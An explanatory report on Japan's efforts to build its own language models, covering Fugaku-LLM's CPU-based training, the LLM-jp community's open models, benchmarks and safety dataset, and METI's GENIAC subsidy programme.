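# Japan's domestic foundation models: Fugaku-LLM, LLM-jp and GENIAC

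## Why Japan began training its own models, and what Fugaku-LLM showed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text; ChatGPT runs on one. LLMs are the best-known kind of foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Since 2023 Japan's government has given companies and institutes subsidies and computer time to train such models in Japan. Fugaku-LLM, released in May 2024, was one of the first results. Seven partners built it on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, which has none of the graphics chips that nearly every other developer uses.

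Several public bodies support these efforts. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) makes industrial policy, and the agency NEDO funds technology projects on its behalf, including GENIAC, which subsidises model developers. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute, leads the open research community LLM-jp. RIKEN, a government-backed research institute, houses the Fugaku supercomputer in Kobe. It developed the machine with Fujitsu, and full operation began in March 2021, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026). Fugaku comes under the education and science ministry, MEXT, rather than METI.

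### The situation in 2023

ChatGPT passed 100 million users about two months after its release, and many countries were buying GPUs to train their own models. A GPU is a chip first made for graphics that performs far more multiplications at once than a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. The Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech), which led the Fugaku project, described a worldwide shortage of GPUs in its *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024).

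Language was also a concern. In an interview that Fujitsu (2023) published that July, Kenichi Kobayashi, a research director at the company, described a sense of crisis about it. Developers trained LLMs mainly on English, and he expected the models' Japanese to stay poor unless people in Japan worked on it.

Japanese companies had their own models, but they were small. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. According to Tokyo Tech, most models that Japanese companies developed in 2023 had 7 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion.

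Most of them were also built on foreign models. A developer who trains from scratch starts with random parameters rather than someone else's model. In continued pre-training, which is cheaper, the developer takes an existing model, often an American one such as Meta's Llama, and trains it further on Japanese text. The two methods differ in how much text they use, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) compared 35 models, including Japanese models of both kinds. Those with an English base had received 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese text in continued pre-training, while those trained from scratch had received 130 to 1,050 billion.

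### The project and its partners

Tokyo Tech, Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN announced the project in May 2023. Fujitsu (2023) reported that they had computer time on Fugaku from 24 May 2023 to 31 March 2024, drawn from a share of the machine that the government reserves for its own policies. Nagoya University, the internet company CyberAgent and the start-up Kotoba Technologies joined in August.

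Rio Yokota's group at Tokyo Tech oversaw the work and, together with RIKEN and Fujitsu, sped up communication between processors. Fujitsu also sped up the calculations and ran the training. Tohoku University collected training data and chose the type of model. CyberAgent supplied data, Kotoba moved the training software to Fugaku, and Nagoya studied how to use the finished model to generate 3D shapes.

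Kobayashi said in the Fujitsu interview that the partners wanted to create an environment in which others could develop LLMs, and to gain technical knowledge by setting it up, not to build a Japanese ChatGPT. So the software matters at least as much as the model in judging what they achieved.

### How they moved training to CPUs

Fugaku's processor is Fujitsu's A64FX, a CPU with 48 cores. *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について* (2023), the partners' slide deck for the education ministry (MEXT), compares it with NVIDIA's H100, a leading GPU of the time. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the A64FX has a peak of 13.5 trillion operations per second, while the slides give 1,979 trillion for the H100. That is NVIDIA's figure for matrices with many zeros; for ordinary matrices it is about half. The H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, is only about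 three times as high as the A64FX's. When the project began, LLM training ran at only 10% of Fugaku's theoretical peak.

Kotoba first had to port the training software, Megatron-DeepSpeed, to Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Megatron-DeepSpeed combines a training program from NVIDIA with a Microsoft library that makes it more efficient, and both companies wrote their parts for GPUs. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, describes a port of the same software to the American supercomputer Frontier, but Frontier has GPUs.

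The partners next worked on speeding up the arithmetic. Training an LLM consists mostly of multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers, and programs do this with a library written for the particular chip. The partners rewrote the A64FX's library for the matrices that occur in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. Tokyo Tech reported that matrix multiplication became six times as fast.

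Then they had to divide the model. Kazuki Fujii and Rio Yokota, in *大規模言語モデルの分散並列学習*, reckon about 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 12 for the records that the adjustment method keeps. For 13 billion parameters that makes 208 gigabytes. Each A64FX has 32, according to heise online's *Fugaku Next*, so a single copy of the model needs at least seven of Fugaku's nodes, each a small computer with one processor, before counting any intermediate results. The partners combined three ways of sharing out the work:

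- In data parallelism, each group of nodes holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every step the groups average their gradients, so that all copies stay identical.
- In tensor parallelism, several nodes split each individual matrix multiplication and put the pieces together afterwards. This saves memory but requires communication at every layer of the network.
- In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next node, as on an assembly line. Traffic is light, but nodes stand idle while the line fills and empties.

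*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) explains that data, tensor and pipeline parallelism each trade memory against efficiency differently, and that none is enough alone for the largest models. On Fugaku, the partners relied on tensor and pipeline parallelism to limit the number of copies of the model. Each extra copy needs its own share of text at each step, and past a certain point, processing more text per step stops making training faster.

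The remaining problem was the traffic between nodes. Training averages gradients with an all-reduce, in which every node contributes its numbers and receives the combined result. Fugaku's network, Tofu, links nodes in a six-dimensional grid. Nakamura, Saji, Okawa and colleagues arranged the nodes in rings on this grid and passed data around them in both directions, so that each node exchanged messages only with its immediate neighbours (*富岳上の大規模機械学習におけるAll-reduce通信の高速化*, 2024). They then replaced part of the all-reduce in the LLM training code with their own. Tokyo Tech's fuller Japanese announcement, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), cites this work for its claim that communication became three times as fast.

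By September 2023, training as a whole ran at 25% of peak, against a target of 50%, and the partners published no later figure. Tokyo Tech's Japanese text applies the sixfold gain loosely to computing speed in training, while the English text applies it to matrix multiplication. The English version is more plausible, because a sixfold gain on the original 10% would have brought training to 60% of peak, above the partners' own target.

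### The run and what it cost in computation

Fugaku-LLM has 13 billion parameters. The partners trained it from scratch on 380 billion tokens. About 60% of these, or around 230 billion, were Japanese, which is near the low end of the range for Japanese models trained from scratch. The rest were English, mathematics and program code. Training used 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, or 8.7% of the machine according to The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN*.

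A standard formula estimates the computation in such a run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations each. Training Fugaku-LLM therefore took 6 × 13 billion parameters × 380 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 took ten times as many, at 3 × 10²³.

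The formula covers only the arithmetic of one successful run. It omits the part of the transformer's work that grows with the length of the text, any calculations the software repeats to save memory, and all trial runs, failed runs and later fine-tuning. For a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only those parameters. It also doesn't give the run's duration, which depends on how much of the hardware's peak speed the software reaches.

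Tokyo Tech published neither the training time nor the throughput, writing only that Fugaku's CPUs could now train an LLM in a realistic time. According to the MEXT slides, one node has a 32-bit peak of 6.76 trillion operations per second, so 13,824 nodes have a combined peak of about 9.3 × 10¹⁶. As a rough estimate, 3 × 10²² operations would take about 15 days at 25% of that peak, or 37 days at the original 10%. Kobayashi gave figures of the same order in July 2023, saying that a run of GPT-3's size would take 150 days on 30,000 nodes and that he hoped to cut this to 30 days.

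A two-week run on a small part of a national computer is practical, and to that extent the partners proved their point about CPUs. But fewer than 200 H100s match the peak 16-bit speed of the 13,824 nodes, even at the H100's lower figure. Without a published time, power bill or cost, no one can show that Fugaku was a sensible substitute for GPUs, except for a country that already owned it and could not get GPUs.

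The Next Platform suggested that all of Fugaku might train a model of 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both figures are 11.5 times those for Fugaku-LLM, because the full machine has 11.5 times as many nodes as that run used. But computation grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so the larger run would need about 130 times the operations and take 11.5 times as long, even with 11.5 times the hardware. At 25% of peak performance, it would occupy the whole machine for more than five months.

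### What the scores meant

Tokyo Tech reported that Fugaku-LLM scored an average of 5.5 on Japanese MT-Bench, and 9.18 in the humanities and social sciences. Stability AI provides the Japanese version of the benchmark, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Another LLM marks each answer out of 10.

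A score of this kind depends on both the model and the judge. One judge may score more harshly than another, give longer answers higher scores or miss more arithmetic errors, and a new version of the same judge can change every score. So a 5.5 from one judge and a 6.5 from another do not show which model is better. Tokyo Tech did not name the judge in either announcement, so its figures should not appear in a table beside later ones.

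The 9.18 also needs care because it comes from only ten questions, a small basis for a claim about a whole field. If the eight categories count equally, the other seven must average about 5.0, so the model was good at essay-style answers and middling or worse at the rest.

Tokyo Tech claimed that Fugaku-LLM ranked first among open models made in Japan and trained on their developers' own data. That group excludes foreign models, closed Japanese models and Japanese models built on foreign weights, the approach most Japanese developers took. Tokyo Tech published no scores for the excluded models, so the result doesn't show whether training from scratch beat continued pre-training, even in 2024. Tokyo Tech also argued that having 13 billion parameters probably made the model stronger than other domestic ones, but LLM-jp had released a model of the same size in October 2023, according to NII.

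### Whether training from scratch made it transparent

Tokyo Tech called Fugaku-LLM superior in transparency and safety because the team could follow the entire training process. This is right for the team itself. Yokota's group knew what data had gone into its model, while developers who continue training Llama do not know all the data Meta used. When their model gives a strange answer, they cannot always tell whether the fault lies in their own Japanese text or in the original model.

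Outsiders gained much less, because the partners published the source code and, under their own terms of use, the model's weights, but no dataset. The Japanese text belonged to CyberAgent, and Tokyo Tech described it in English as proprietary. Researchers elsewhere therefore cannot check whether the benchmark's questions were in the training text, or trace a bias to the pages it came from. Llama also has open weights but closed data.

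When the partners announced the project, Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University described plans for an open-source model with transparent and traceable training data, so that scientists could study bias and false answers properly, according to a statement published by Fujitsu. But the use of proprietary data prevented anyone outside the partnership from studying the model this way. Models can be trained from scratch without this restriction, as LLM-jp publishes pre-training corpora and the scripts that build them.

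### What followed

No second Fugaku-LLM seems to have appeared. Yokota's laboratory was already working on Swallow, a family of models made by continued pre-training on Llama 2. According to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024), the team trained them on NVIDIA GPUs at a public computing centre. The family grew, and Fujii later counted 12 series of released Swallow models, including some based on Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. The laboratory had led the from-scratch project on Japanese CPUs, but it was now building most of its models from American weights on American chips.

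RIKEN has moved to GPUs too. In July 2026 it began operating RIKYU, an NVIDIA-based system that researchers may use to develop open foundation models, according to ServerNews' *Для ИИ и для «квантов»* (2026). Fugaku went offline that November after someone gained unauthorised access to it. RIKEN had set no date for its return when Xinhua reported the shutdown.

Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, should be running around 2030. It will be the first Japanese flagship machine with GPUs. Fujitsu is designing the CPU, MONAKA-X, and NVIDIA is leading the GPU design, according to insideHPC's *RIKEN Teams with Fujitsu and NVIDIA on FugakuNEXT HPC-AI Platform* (2025). RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026) gives the reasons for the choice. RIKEN wanted an accelerator with an open software ecosystem and a track record in large supercomputers, and one already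 widely available so that users could adapt their programs before the machine opens. The CPU must still run programs compiled for Fugaku.

Tokyo Tech had hoped that the lessons of Fugaku-LLM would feed into the design of FugakuNEXT. It is hard to establish whether they did, but the choice of an NVIDIA GPU fits what the partners told the ministry in October 2023, that the gap in 16-bit arithmetic led directly to a gap in real training speed. The choice fits less well with their other argument, that a Japanese-made CPU mattered for economic security. When RIKEN (2025) announced NVIDIA's role, it still presented FugakuNEXT as a way to secure national sovereignty in AI. The machine is meant to reach at least 50 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in actual AI work. At that rate, the arithmetic of the whole Fugaku-LLM run would take about ten minutes.

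## LLM-jp: open models from a research community

LLM-jp began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 researchers in natural language processing. They set out to train Japanese models from scratch and publish everything used to build them, including the kind of training text that the Fugaku partners kept private. Their models have ranged from 150 million to 172 billion parameters.

### How the community works

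The members gave their reasons in *LLM-jp* (2024), the project's paper. A few large organisations controlled most of the money and computing power for LLMs, and the developers of the strongest models no longer published how they built them. Only 0.11% of GPT-3's training data was Japanese. The members also worried that English-centred models would overshadow Japanese culture, and that relying on foreign models would send Japan's intellectual assets abroad. They concluded that the work needed many institutions, and they promised to share everything, including their discussions and failures.

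NII organises the community, which had more than 2,600 participants by the end of March 2026, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"*. That figure includes people who only exchange information at meetings and on Slack, so it doesn't measure the size of the workforce. NII's poster *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* lists 19 project researchers at the institute's LLM centre.

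Nine working groups divide the research. Daisuke Kawahara of Waseda University leads the group that collects and filters text, and Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University leads the group that trains the models. Yusuke Miyao's group at the University of Tokyo tunes and tests the models, and Satoshi Sekine of NII heads the safety group. Others work on images, spoken dialogue, robots, academic text and why LLMs behave as they do. Rio Yokota, whose group oversaw Fugaku-LLM, contributes expertise in parallel computing.

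NII founded its LLM centre in April 2024 with money from the education ministry, MEXT. The ministry's project is about the transparency and reliability of generative AI, and the centre's researchers study how models arrive at their output and how to limit the effects of biased or tampered data. They need models whose training text they can inspect, so a model can be useful to them even if other models are better chatbots.

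### From 13 billion to 172 billion parameters

In May 2023 nobody in the model-building group had solid experience of training a model with over 10 billion parameters on more than ten machines. The group chose a 13-billion-parameter model as its first target and used mdx, a cloud platform that universities and public institutes jointly run. The group had 128 NVIDIA A100 GPUs available, but the network kept losing data between them. The members could not fix this in time, so they trained on 96 GPUs. The run took 26 days, including about five lost to stoppages.

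NII released LLM-jp-13B in October 2023 and described it in *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters* (2023). Its training text contained about 300 billion tokens, nearly half Japanese and nearly half English. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training took 2.3 × 10²² operations, about three quarters of the computation used to train Fugaku-LLM.

A high score on llm-jp-eval, LLM-jp's own benchmark, is weak evidence that a model answers open-ended questions well. In an early attempt at fine-tuning (training a model further on sample questions and answers so that it follows instructions), the members used jaster, a set of exercises they had converted from older Japanese language-processing datasets. The benchmark uses different questions from some of the same datasets, and adding jaster to the other tuning data raised the model's average score from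 0.39 to 0.54. But jaster's answers are short, and the model apparently learned to be just as brief everywhere. On open-ended questions, a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5 only 7% of the time. After the members dropped jaster and added Japanese examples written by people, among other changes, the rate rose to 60%.

The 172-billion-parameter model followed in December 2024. NII trained it from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens. METI's GENIAC programme paid for the computing power for roughly the first 0.4 trillion, on machines from Google Cloud Japan. A grant from MEXT, the education ministry, paid for the rest, on the cloud of the Japanese company SAKURA Internet, according to NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*. NEDO reported that the run was only about one sixth complete when GENIAC's support ended in August 2024.

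The training text included 592 billion Japanese tokens, and NII used about 400 billion of them twice, so Japanese made up nearly half of the total. Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 70 times as many as Fugaku-LLM and seven times as many as GPT-3, which was about the same size but was trained on much less text.

The result was modest for that much computation. NEDO's summary, written during training, included a forecast that the finished model would come close to GPT-4. The finished model scored 0.613 on llm-jp-eval, against 0.590 for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. LLM-jp soon surpassed it with a smaller model that uses only 22 billion parameters on each token, according to NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 MoE Series*. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4* reports that, with extra pre-training and improved tuning, a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored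 6.30 on Japanese MT-Bench, slightly above the 6.21 of an earlier model with 13 billion.

LLM-jp-4, the series that began in April 2026, is smaller than the 172B model and has learned from far more text:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-13B | October 2023 | 13 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
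| LLM-jp-4 8B | April 2026 | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | April 2026 | 32.1 billion (3.8 billion active) | 11.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | by August 2026 | 33.2 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

The 8B model has a twentieth of the 172B model's parameters, but its training took more than a quarter as much computation. A small model costs less to run, so the extra training saves money each time someone uses the model.

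### How NII made LLM-jp-4

NII trained the first two models on ABCI 3.0, a public computing system for AI. It started from a collection of about 19.5 trillion tokens, six times as large as the corpus for the previous series. Of these, 17.8 trillion are English and only about 0.7 trillion, or 3.6%, are Japanese. The rest are Chinese, Korean and program code. The Japanese part includes government and parliamentary documents. The National Diet Library supplied a list of web addresses from its archive, and the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics provided a web corpus.

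NII ran experiments to decide how heavily to sample each part of the collection, then drew about 10.5 trillion tokens from it for pre-training. The share of Japanese in the training data can therefore differ from the collection's 3.6%. Using every Japanese token once would make it 6.7%, and using each twice about 13%. Matching the share in the 172B run would take about seven passes through the Japanese text. LLM-jp-4 is a Japanese model in that a Japanese institute built it and tested it for Japanese, but it was trained mostly on other languages.

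The next stage was mid-training, which Jun Suzuki's symposium slides (2025) describe as equivalent to continued pre-training. Developers change the data, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) or the length of the texts, and usually switch to better text or to material for particular skills. LLM-jp had done something similar on a small scale in 2023, when it finished the 13B run with 27 billion tokens of its cleanest text. For LLM-jp-4, mid-training used about 1.2 trillion tokens. NII combined its pre-training corpus with synthetic data (text generated by LLMs), some of it in the form of instructions and answers. The finished models can handle about 65,000 tokens at a time.

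Synthetic data are attractive because Japanese text is scarce. According to a project report from ABCI, by early 2025 NII had used trained LLMs to write Japanese text under several sets of rules but was still testing whether this text helped.

The models were then fine-tuned on 22 Japanese and English datasets. A later report from ABCI describes 5.4 billion tokens of examples that NII synthesised from about 1.3 million instructions. NII also trained the "thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on about 150,000 preference examples, in which one answer to a prompt is marked as better than another. The method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. NII did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives rewards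 for good ones.

### How a mixture of experts works

The 8B model is dense, meaning that all of its parameters work on every token. The 32B-A3B model is a mixture of experts (MoE). Like other transformers, it consists of layers, each with an attention part, which relates a token to those before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In an MoE, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network. LLM-jp's model has 128 of them per layer. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and selects eight, and the layer adds up their results:

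output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and g₁ to g₈ are weights calculated from the router's scores. The router learns during training which experts to choose, and nobody assigns an expert to law or to Japanese grammar. It may choose a different eight for the next token.

LLM-jp gives the model's size as 32.1 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion, or 12%, are active for any token. Each token uses only eight of the 128 experts, or 6%, but it also passes through shared parts such as attention. By subtraction, the experts together hold about 30 billion parameters. The eight chosen experts and the shared parts each contribute about 1.9 billion of the active parameters.

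Training the MoE took less than half as many operations as training the 8B model, and the MoE scored a little higher. But it needs more memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token and so all 32 billion parameters normally have to be loaded. At two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes, compared with 17 for the 8B model.

### What the scores prove

NII announced that LLM-jp-4 had surpassed GPT-4o, based on MT-Bench in Japanese and English with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. On the Japanese version, the 8B model scored 7.54 and the MoE 7.82, against 7.29 for GPT-4o and 7.14 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table below adds two other tests with the same judge: llm-jp-instructions, which has 400 questions written by people, and AnswerCarefully, which tests safety. Results for both come from the model card that LLM-jp published with the 33B model. The reasoning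 models ran at their medium setting.

| Model | Japanese MT-Bench | llm-jp-instructions | AnswerCarefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 | 3.61 | 3.70 |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 8.00 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.33 | 3.16 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.29 | 4.07 | 4.00 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 8.87 | 4.82 | 4.43 |

GPT-4o beat all three LLM-jp models on both of the other tests, so the claim of "surpassing GPT-4o" holds only for MT-Bench. The 8B model beat GPT-4o on that test only when it used more reasoning. At its low reasoning setting, it scored 7.23, just below GPT-4o. Verbosity may also have raised the LLM-jp models' MT-Bench scores, since NII later acknowledged that LLM-jp-4 tended to include things the user had not asked for.

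The other evidence comes from llm-jp-eval, which now covers 42 Japanese and English datasets. It mostly compares answers with known solutions, so it doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In Japanese, both April models performed about as well as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model.

The results are good evidence that a public institute in Japan can train a small model from scratch that competes with small models from Alibaba and OpenAI, which was far from obvious in 2023. They don't show that it can match the strongest models. GPT-4o was almost two years old by April 2026, and GPT-5.4, which served as the judge, was well ahead on every test. *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか* (村田, 2026) reports that Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba had each released open models of around 30 billion parameters by August, but LLM-jp's table for its 33B model includes none of them.

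LLM-jp's published scores for the LLM-jp-3 series are not comparable with these, because it used GPT-4o as the judge then and found GPT-5.4 stricter.

### What "fully open" means

LLM-jp calls a model "fully open" when its weights, training data and methods are all public. LLM-jp's releases include the weights, pre-training and mid-training corpora, corpus-building scripts, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), fine-tuning data and evaluation tools. LLM-jp-4 is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

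This lets researchers search the training text for benchmark questions or for the source of a false answer, which they could not do with Fugaku-LLM. LLM-jp has worked on two kinds of search. One matches shared words, which helps to find passages that a model has memorised. The other compares meanings and can find a related document in another language. NII also kept nearly 300 copies of the 172B model, one from every 1,000 training steps, and planned to release them so that others could study how the model's abilities developed.

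LLM-jp-4 is not fully open. LLM-jp withholds some portions of the corpora because of licensing constraints, so nobody outside the project can repeat the training run exactly. Withholding them can be compatible with the Open Source AI Definition, which NII says it took into account, since the definition asks for detailed information about data that a developer cannot legally share.

The 172B model has a different restriction. NII promoted it as fully open, but LLM-jp noted on release that users need approval to download the pre-trained version and may not redistribute it or use it for certain purposes. The same limits apply to the preview versions, though the final chat version is available without approval. The pre-trained version is more valuable for research on how training shapes a model, because fine-tuning has not altered it. According to NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and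 Instruct3*, the models in that series with 13 billion parameters or fewer have the Apache licence.

LLM-jp still uses some foreign work. Its 8B model uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and its MoE uses that of Alibaba's Qwen3. This matters little for independence, because the architectures are published designs that neither company can take back, and LLM-jp trained its own parameters. LLM-jp depends more on the judge it uses to measure its progress, a closed American model that OpenAI can change or withdraw.

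Foreign data may shape the models more than either. For the early versions, LLM-jp machine-translated English instruction sets into Japanese, including one from the American company Databricks. It also translated 12,000 preference examples from Anthropic, so American data helped define what a good Japanese answer was. Synthetic data raise a similar problem, since a model trained on another model's text can pick up its habits and errors. ABCI's report on LLM-jp-4 does not identify the model that wrote the synthetic data. If that model was foreign, LLM-jp-4 is less independent than its training from scratch suggests.

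### Safety and AnswerCarefully

When the safety group began its work, there was no broad Japanese dataset for teaching a model to handle dangerous or sensitive questions. Translation alone would not have been enough, because prejudices, taboos and common crimes differ between countries. When members adapted BBQ, an American test of social bias, they kept five of its nine categories and dropped nationality, race, religion and socio-economic status as too dependent on American society.

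For wider coverage, they made AnswerCarefully, a dataset of 1,800 questions with model answers. Its categories cover 56 specific harms and come from an English dataset, but annotators wrote the questions in Japanese. About 27% of the questions have culture-specific content, although the annotators were not asked to include it. The questions are direct ones that an ordinary user might type, not elaborate attempts to trick a model.

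In *AnswerCarefully*, Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) measured the dataset's effect on the second 13B model. They tuned one version on general examples only and others on the same examples plus AnswerCarefully, then tested each on 336 held-out questions. A GPT-4 judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 means a safety violation. The violation rate was 44.5% without the safety data and 27.4% with it. Repeating the safety data 16 times, to offset the much larger general datasets, lowered the rate to 15.3%. The share of answers that were both safe and useful rose from 43.6% to 71.9%. Japanese MT-Bench scores did not fall, so the model had not become safer by refusing ordinary requests.

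The improvement is real, but its size is uncertain. The test questions come from the same collection as the training examples, and a model may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Human raters also found more violations than GPT-4 did. In an earlier test, three people judged answers to 61 questions, and tuning on the first version of the dataset, repeated 16 times, reduced violations from 68.9% to 47.5%. When GPT-4 judged answers to the newer questions, the rate for the same tuning method was 21.8%. The two question sets differ, but the gap is too large to assume that people would also find a rate of 15.3%.

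Later results were better. NII found only 7 unsafe answers among 181 from the 172B model, fewer than from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The LLM-jp-4 model card gives average ratings instead, and GPT-4o has the highest at 4.00. Suzuki and colleagues had advised against such averages because the steps on the scale are not equal. An answer that moves from 2 to 3 stops being unsafe, while one that moves from 4 to 5 only becomes more helpful. LLM-jp also warns in the card that it has not tuned the models to ensure safe output, so companies that build on them will have to do their own safety work. NII attached a similar warning to its first model in 2023.

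### LLM-jp-4.1 and the larger model still to come

In September 2026 NII released improved versions of the 8B, 32B-A3B and 33B models as LLM-jp-4.1. NII changed only the training after mid-training, according to its *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026). The new models are better at science and mathematics, give more concise answers and can call outside programs, an ability they need to work as agents. NII plans to add reinforcement learning in LLM-jp-4.2.

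NII has also promised a much larger MoE, LLM-jp-4 332B-A31B, with about 332 billion parameters, about 31 billion of them active. NII scheduled it for the fiscal year that ends in March 2027, and it was not yet on LLM-jp's release page in late November 2026. If NII trains it on the same 11.7 trillion tokens, the run will take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly as many as the 172B model took two years earlier.

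## GENIAC: how the industry ministry subsidises model development

The industry ministry (METI) and NEDO started GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in February 2024, mainly to subsidise the computing that companies and institutes need to train models. The programme paid for the first part of training LLM-jp's 172B-parameter model. By June 2026 NEDO had chosen 70 projects in four cycles. Over that time the typical project changed from a general Japanese language model to a model for one field, such as surgery or car repair.

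### From application to result

The money comes through NEDO's research programme on post-5G communications infrastructure, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). NEDO issues an open call for proposals and selects the projects. When it called for robot models in early 2026, applicants had about a month to apply, and the results followed less than two months later (METI, *Selection of Nine R&D Themes*, 2026). Work starts soon after selection. The online shopping and finance group Rakuten announced on 15 July 2025 that it had won a place in the third cycle and planned to begin in August (Rakuten, 2025).

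In each of the first three cycles, developers had six to eight months. METI helps them secure computing capacity and subsidises what they pay for it, so they use different hardware. NII used Google's cloud in the first cycle, and Karakuri, which makes customer-support software, planned to train on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Some of a subsidy meant to build Japanese capability therefore goes to American cloud companies. Rakuten used its own GPU cluster, and the start-up Sakana AI chose the Japanese provider Sakura Internet for the fourth cycle, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*.

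METI announced the fourth cycle without giving its budget or the share of costs it would cover. Rakuten disclosed only that GENIAC had paid part of its training cost. Without the budget and the cost share, nobody can work out how much public money went into any one model.

Developers also have to share some of what they learn. For every project, NEDO publishes a one-page outline of the work, the planned model, the route to customers and what the developer will release. The amount released varies widely. NII promised its model, code and know-how. Airion, which trains a model to write control programs for factory machines, told NEDO that releasing the model would be difficult because it would contain confidential manufacturing information, and offered a benchmark and trial results instead. Sakana AI's outline for the fourth cycle lists only know-how.

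The rest of the programme helps developers make contacts. They exchange information on Slack and at seminars, and METI introduces them to possible customers and investors. METI's *Building a Generative AI Ecosystem through Policy Support* (2026) describes a networking event in May 2025 where 18 supported companies met about 120 people interested in the models.

### Seventy projects in four cycles

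| Cycle | Period | Projects | Main kinds of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | 10 | Seven broad language models; also driving, speech and legal or medical reasoning |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 20 | Drug discovery, video, anime, pharmacy, food retail, climate, business documents |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | Surgery, construction, satellite images, factory control, medicine, finance |
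| 4 | Fiscal 2026 | 16 | Security cameras, drones, car repair, ageing, materials, driverless taxis |

NEDO's later list of the second cycle has 19 projects and includes none by the company Alt. The 70 projects had 48 lead developers, counting Preferred Networks and its affiliate Preferred Elements as one. Only that pair and the AI company ABEJA took part in every cycle.

Preferred's four projects illustrate the programme's shift from large, general models towards smaller or more specialised ones. In the first cycle, according to NEDO, it planned a 100-billion-parameter model for text, images and speech, and trial pre-training of a 1-trillion-parameter model. For the second, it proposed a mixture-of-experts model with at most 30 billion parameters. In the third, it worked on a small model to interpret images from drones and surveillance cameras, and in the fourth, on a model to predict how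 materials behave, particularly in batteries. ABEJA moved from a broad language model to an assistant for car mechanics.

METI has renamed this part of GENIAC "Domain-Specific Model Development". The main exception to this domain-specific focus in the fourth cycle is Sakana AI, which plans continued pre-training and further tuning of a general model with about 1 trillion parameters. The company describes this as a first for Japan at that size.

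Few of the specialised developers train their models from scratch. In the fourth cycle only Epigenetic AI expressly plans to, and its model doesn't handle language. The 66-billion-parameter model will estimate a person's biological age and risk of disease from chemical marks on DNA. Its training data will cover 30 million DNA positions in each of 44,000 blood samples, or 1.32 trillion tokens.

Starting from an existing model saves a lot of computation. According to NEDO, Ubitus and Deepreneur planned in the second cycle to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on another 200 billion tokens of Japanese, Chinese and Korean. By the usual formula, this would take about 4.9 × 10²³ operations, less than a quarter of the computation for the LLM-jp 172B run, even though the model is more than twice as large.

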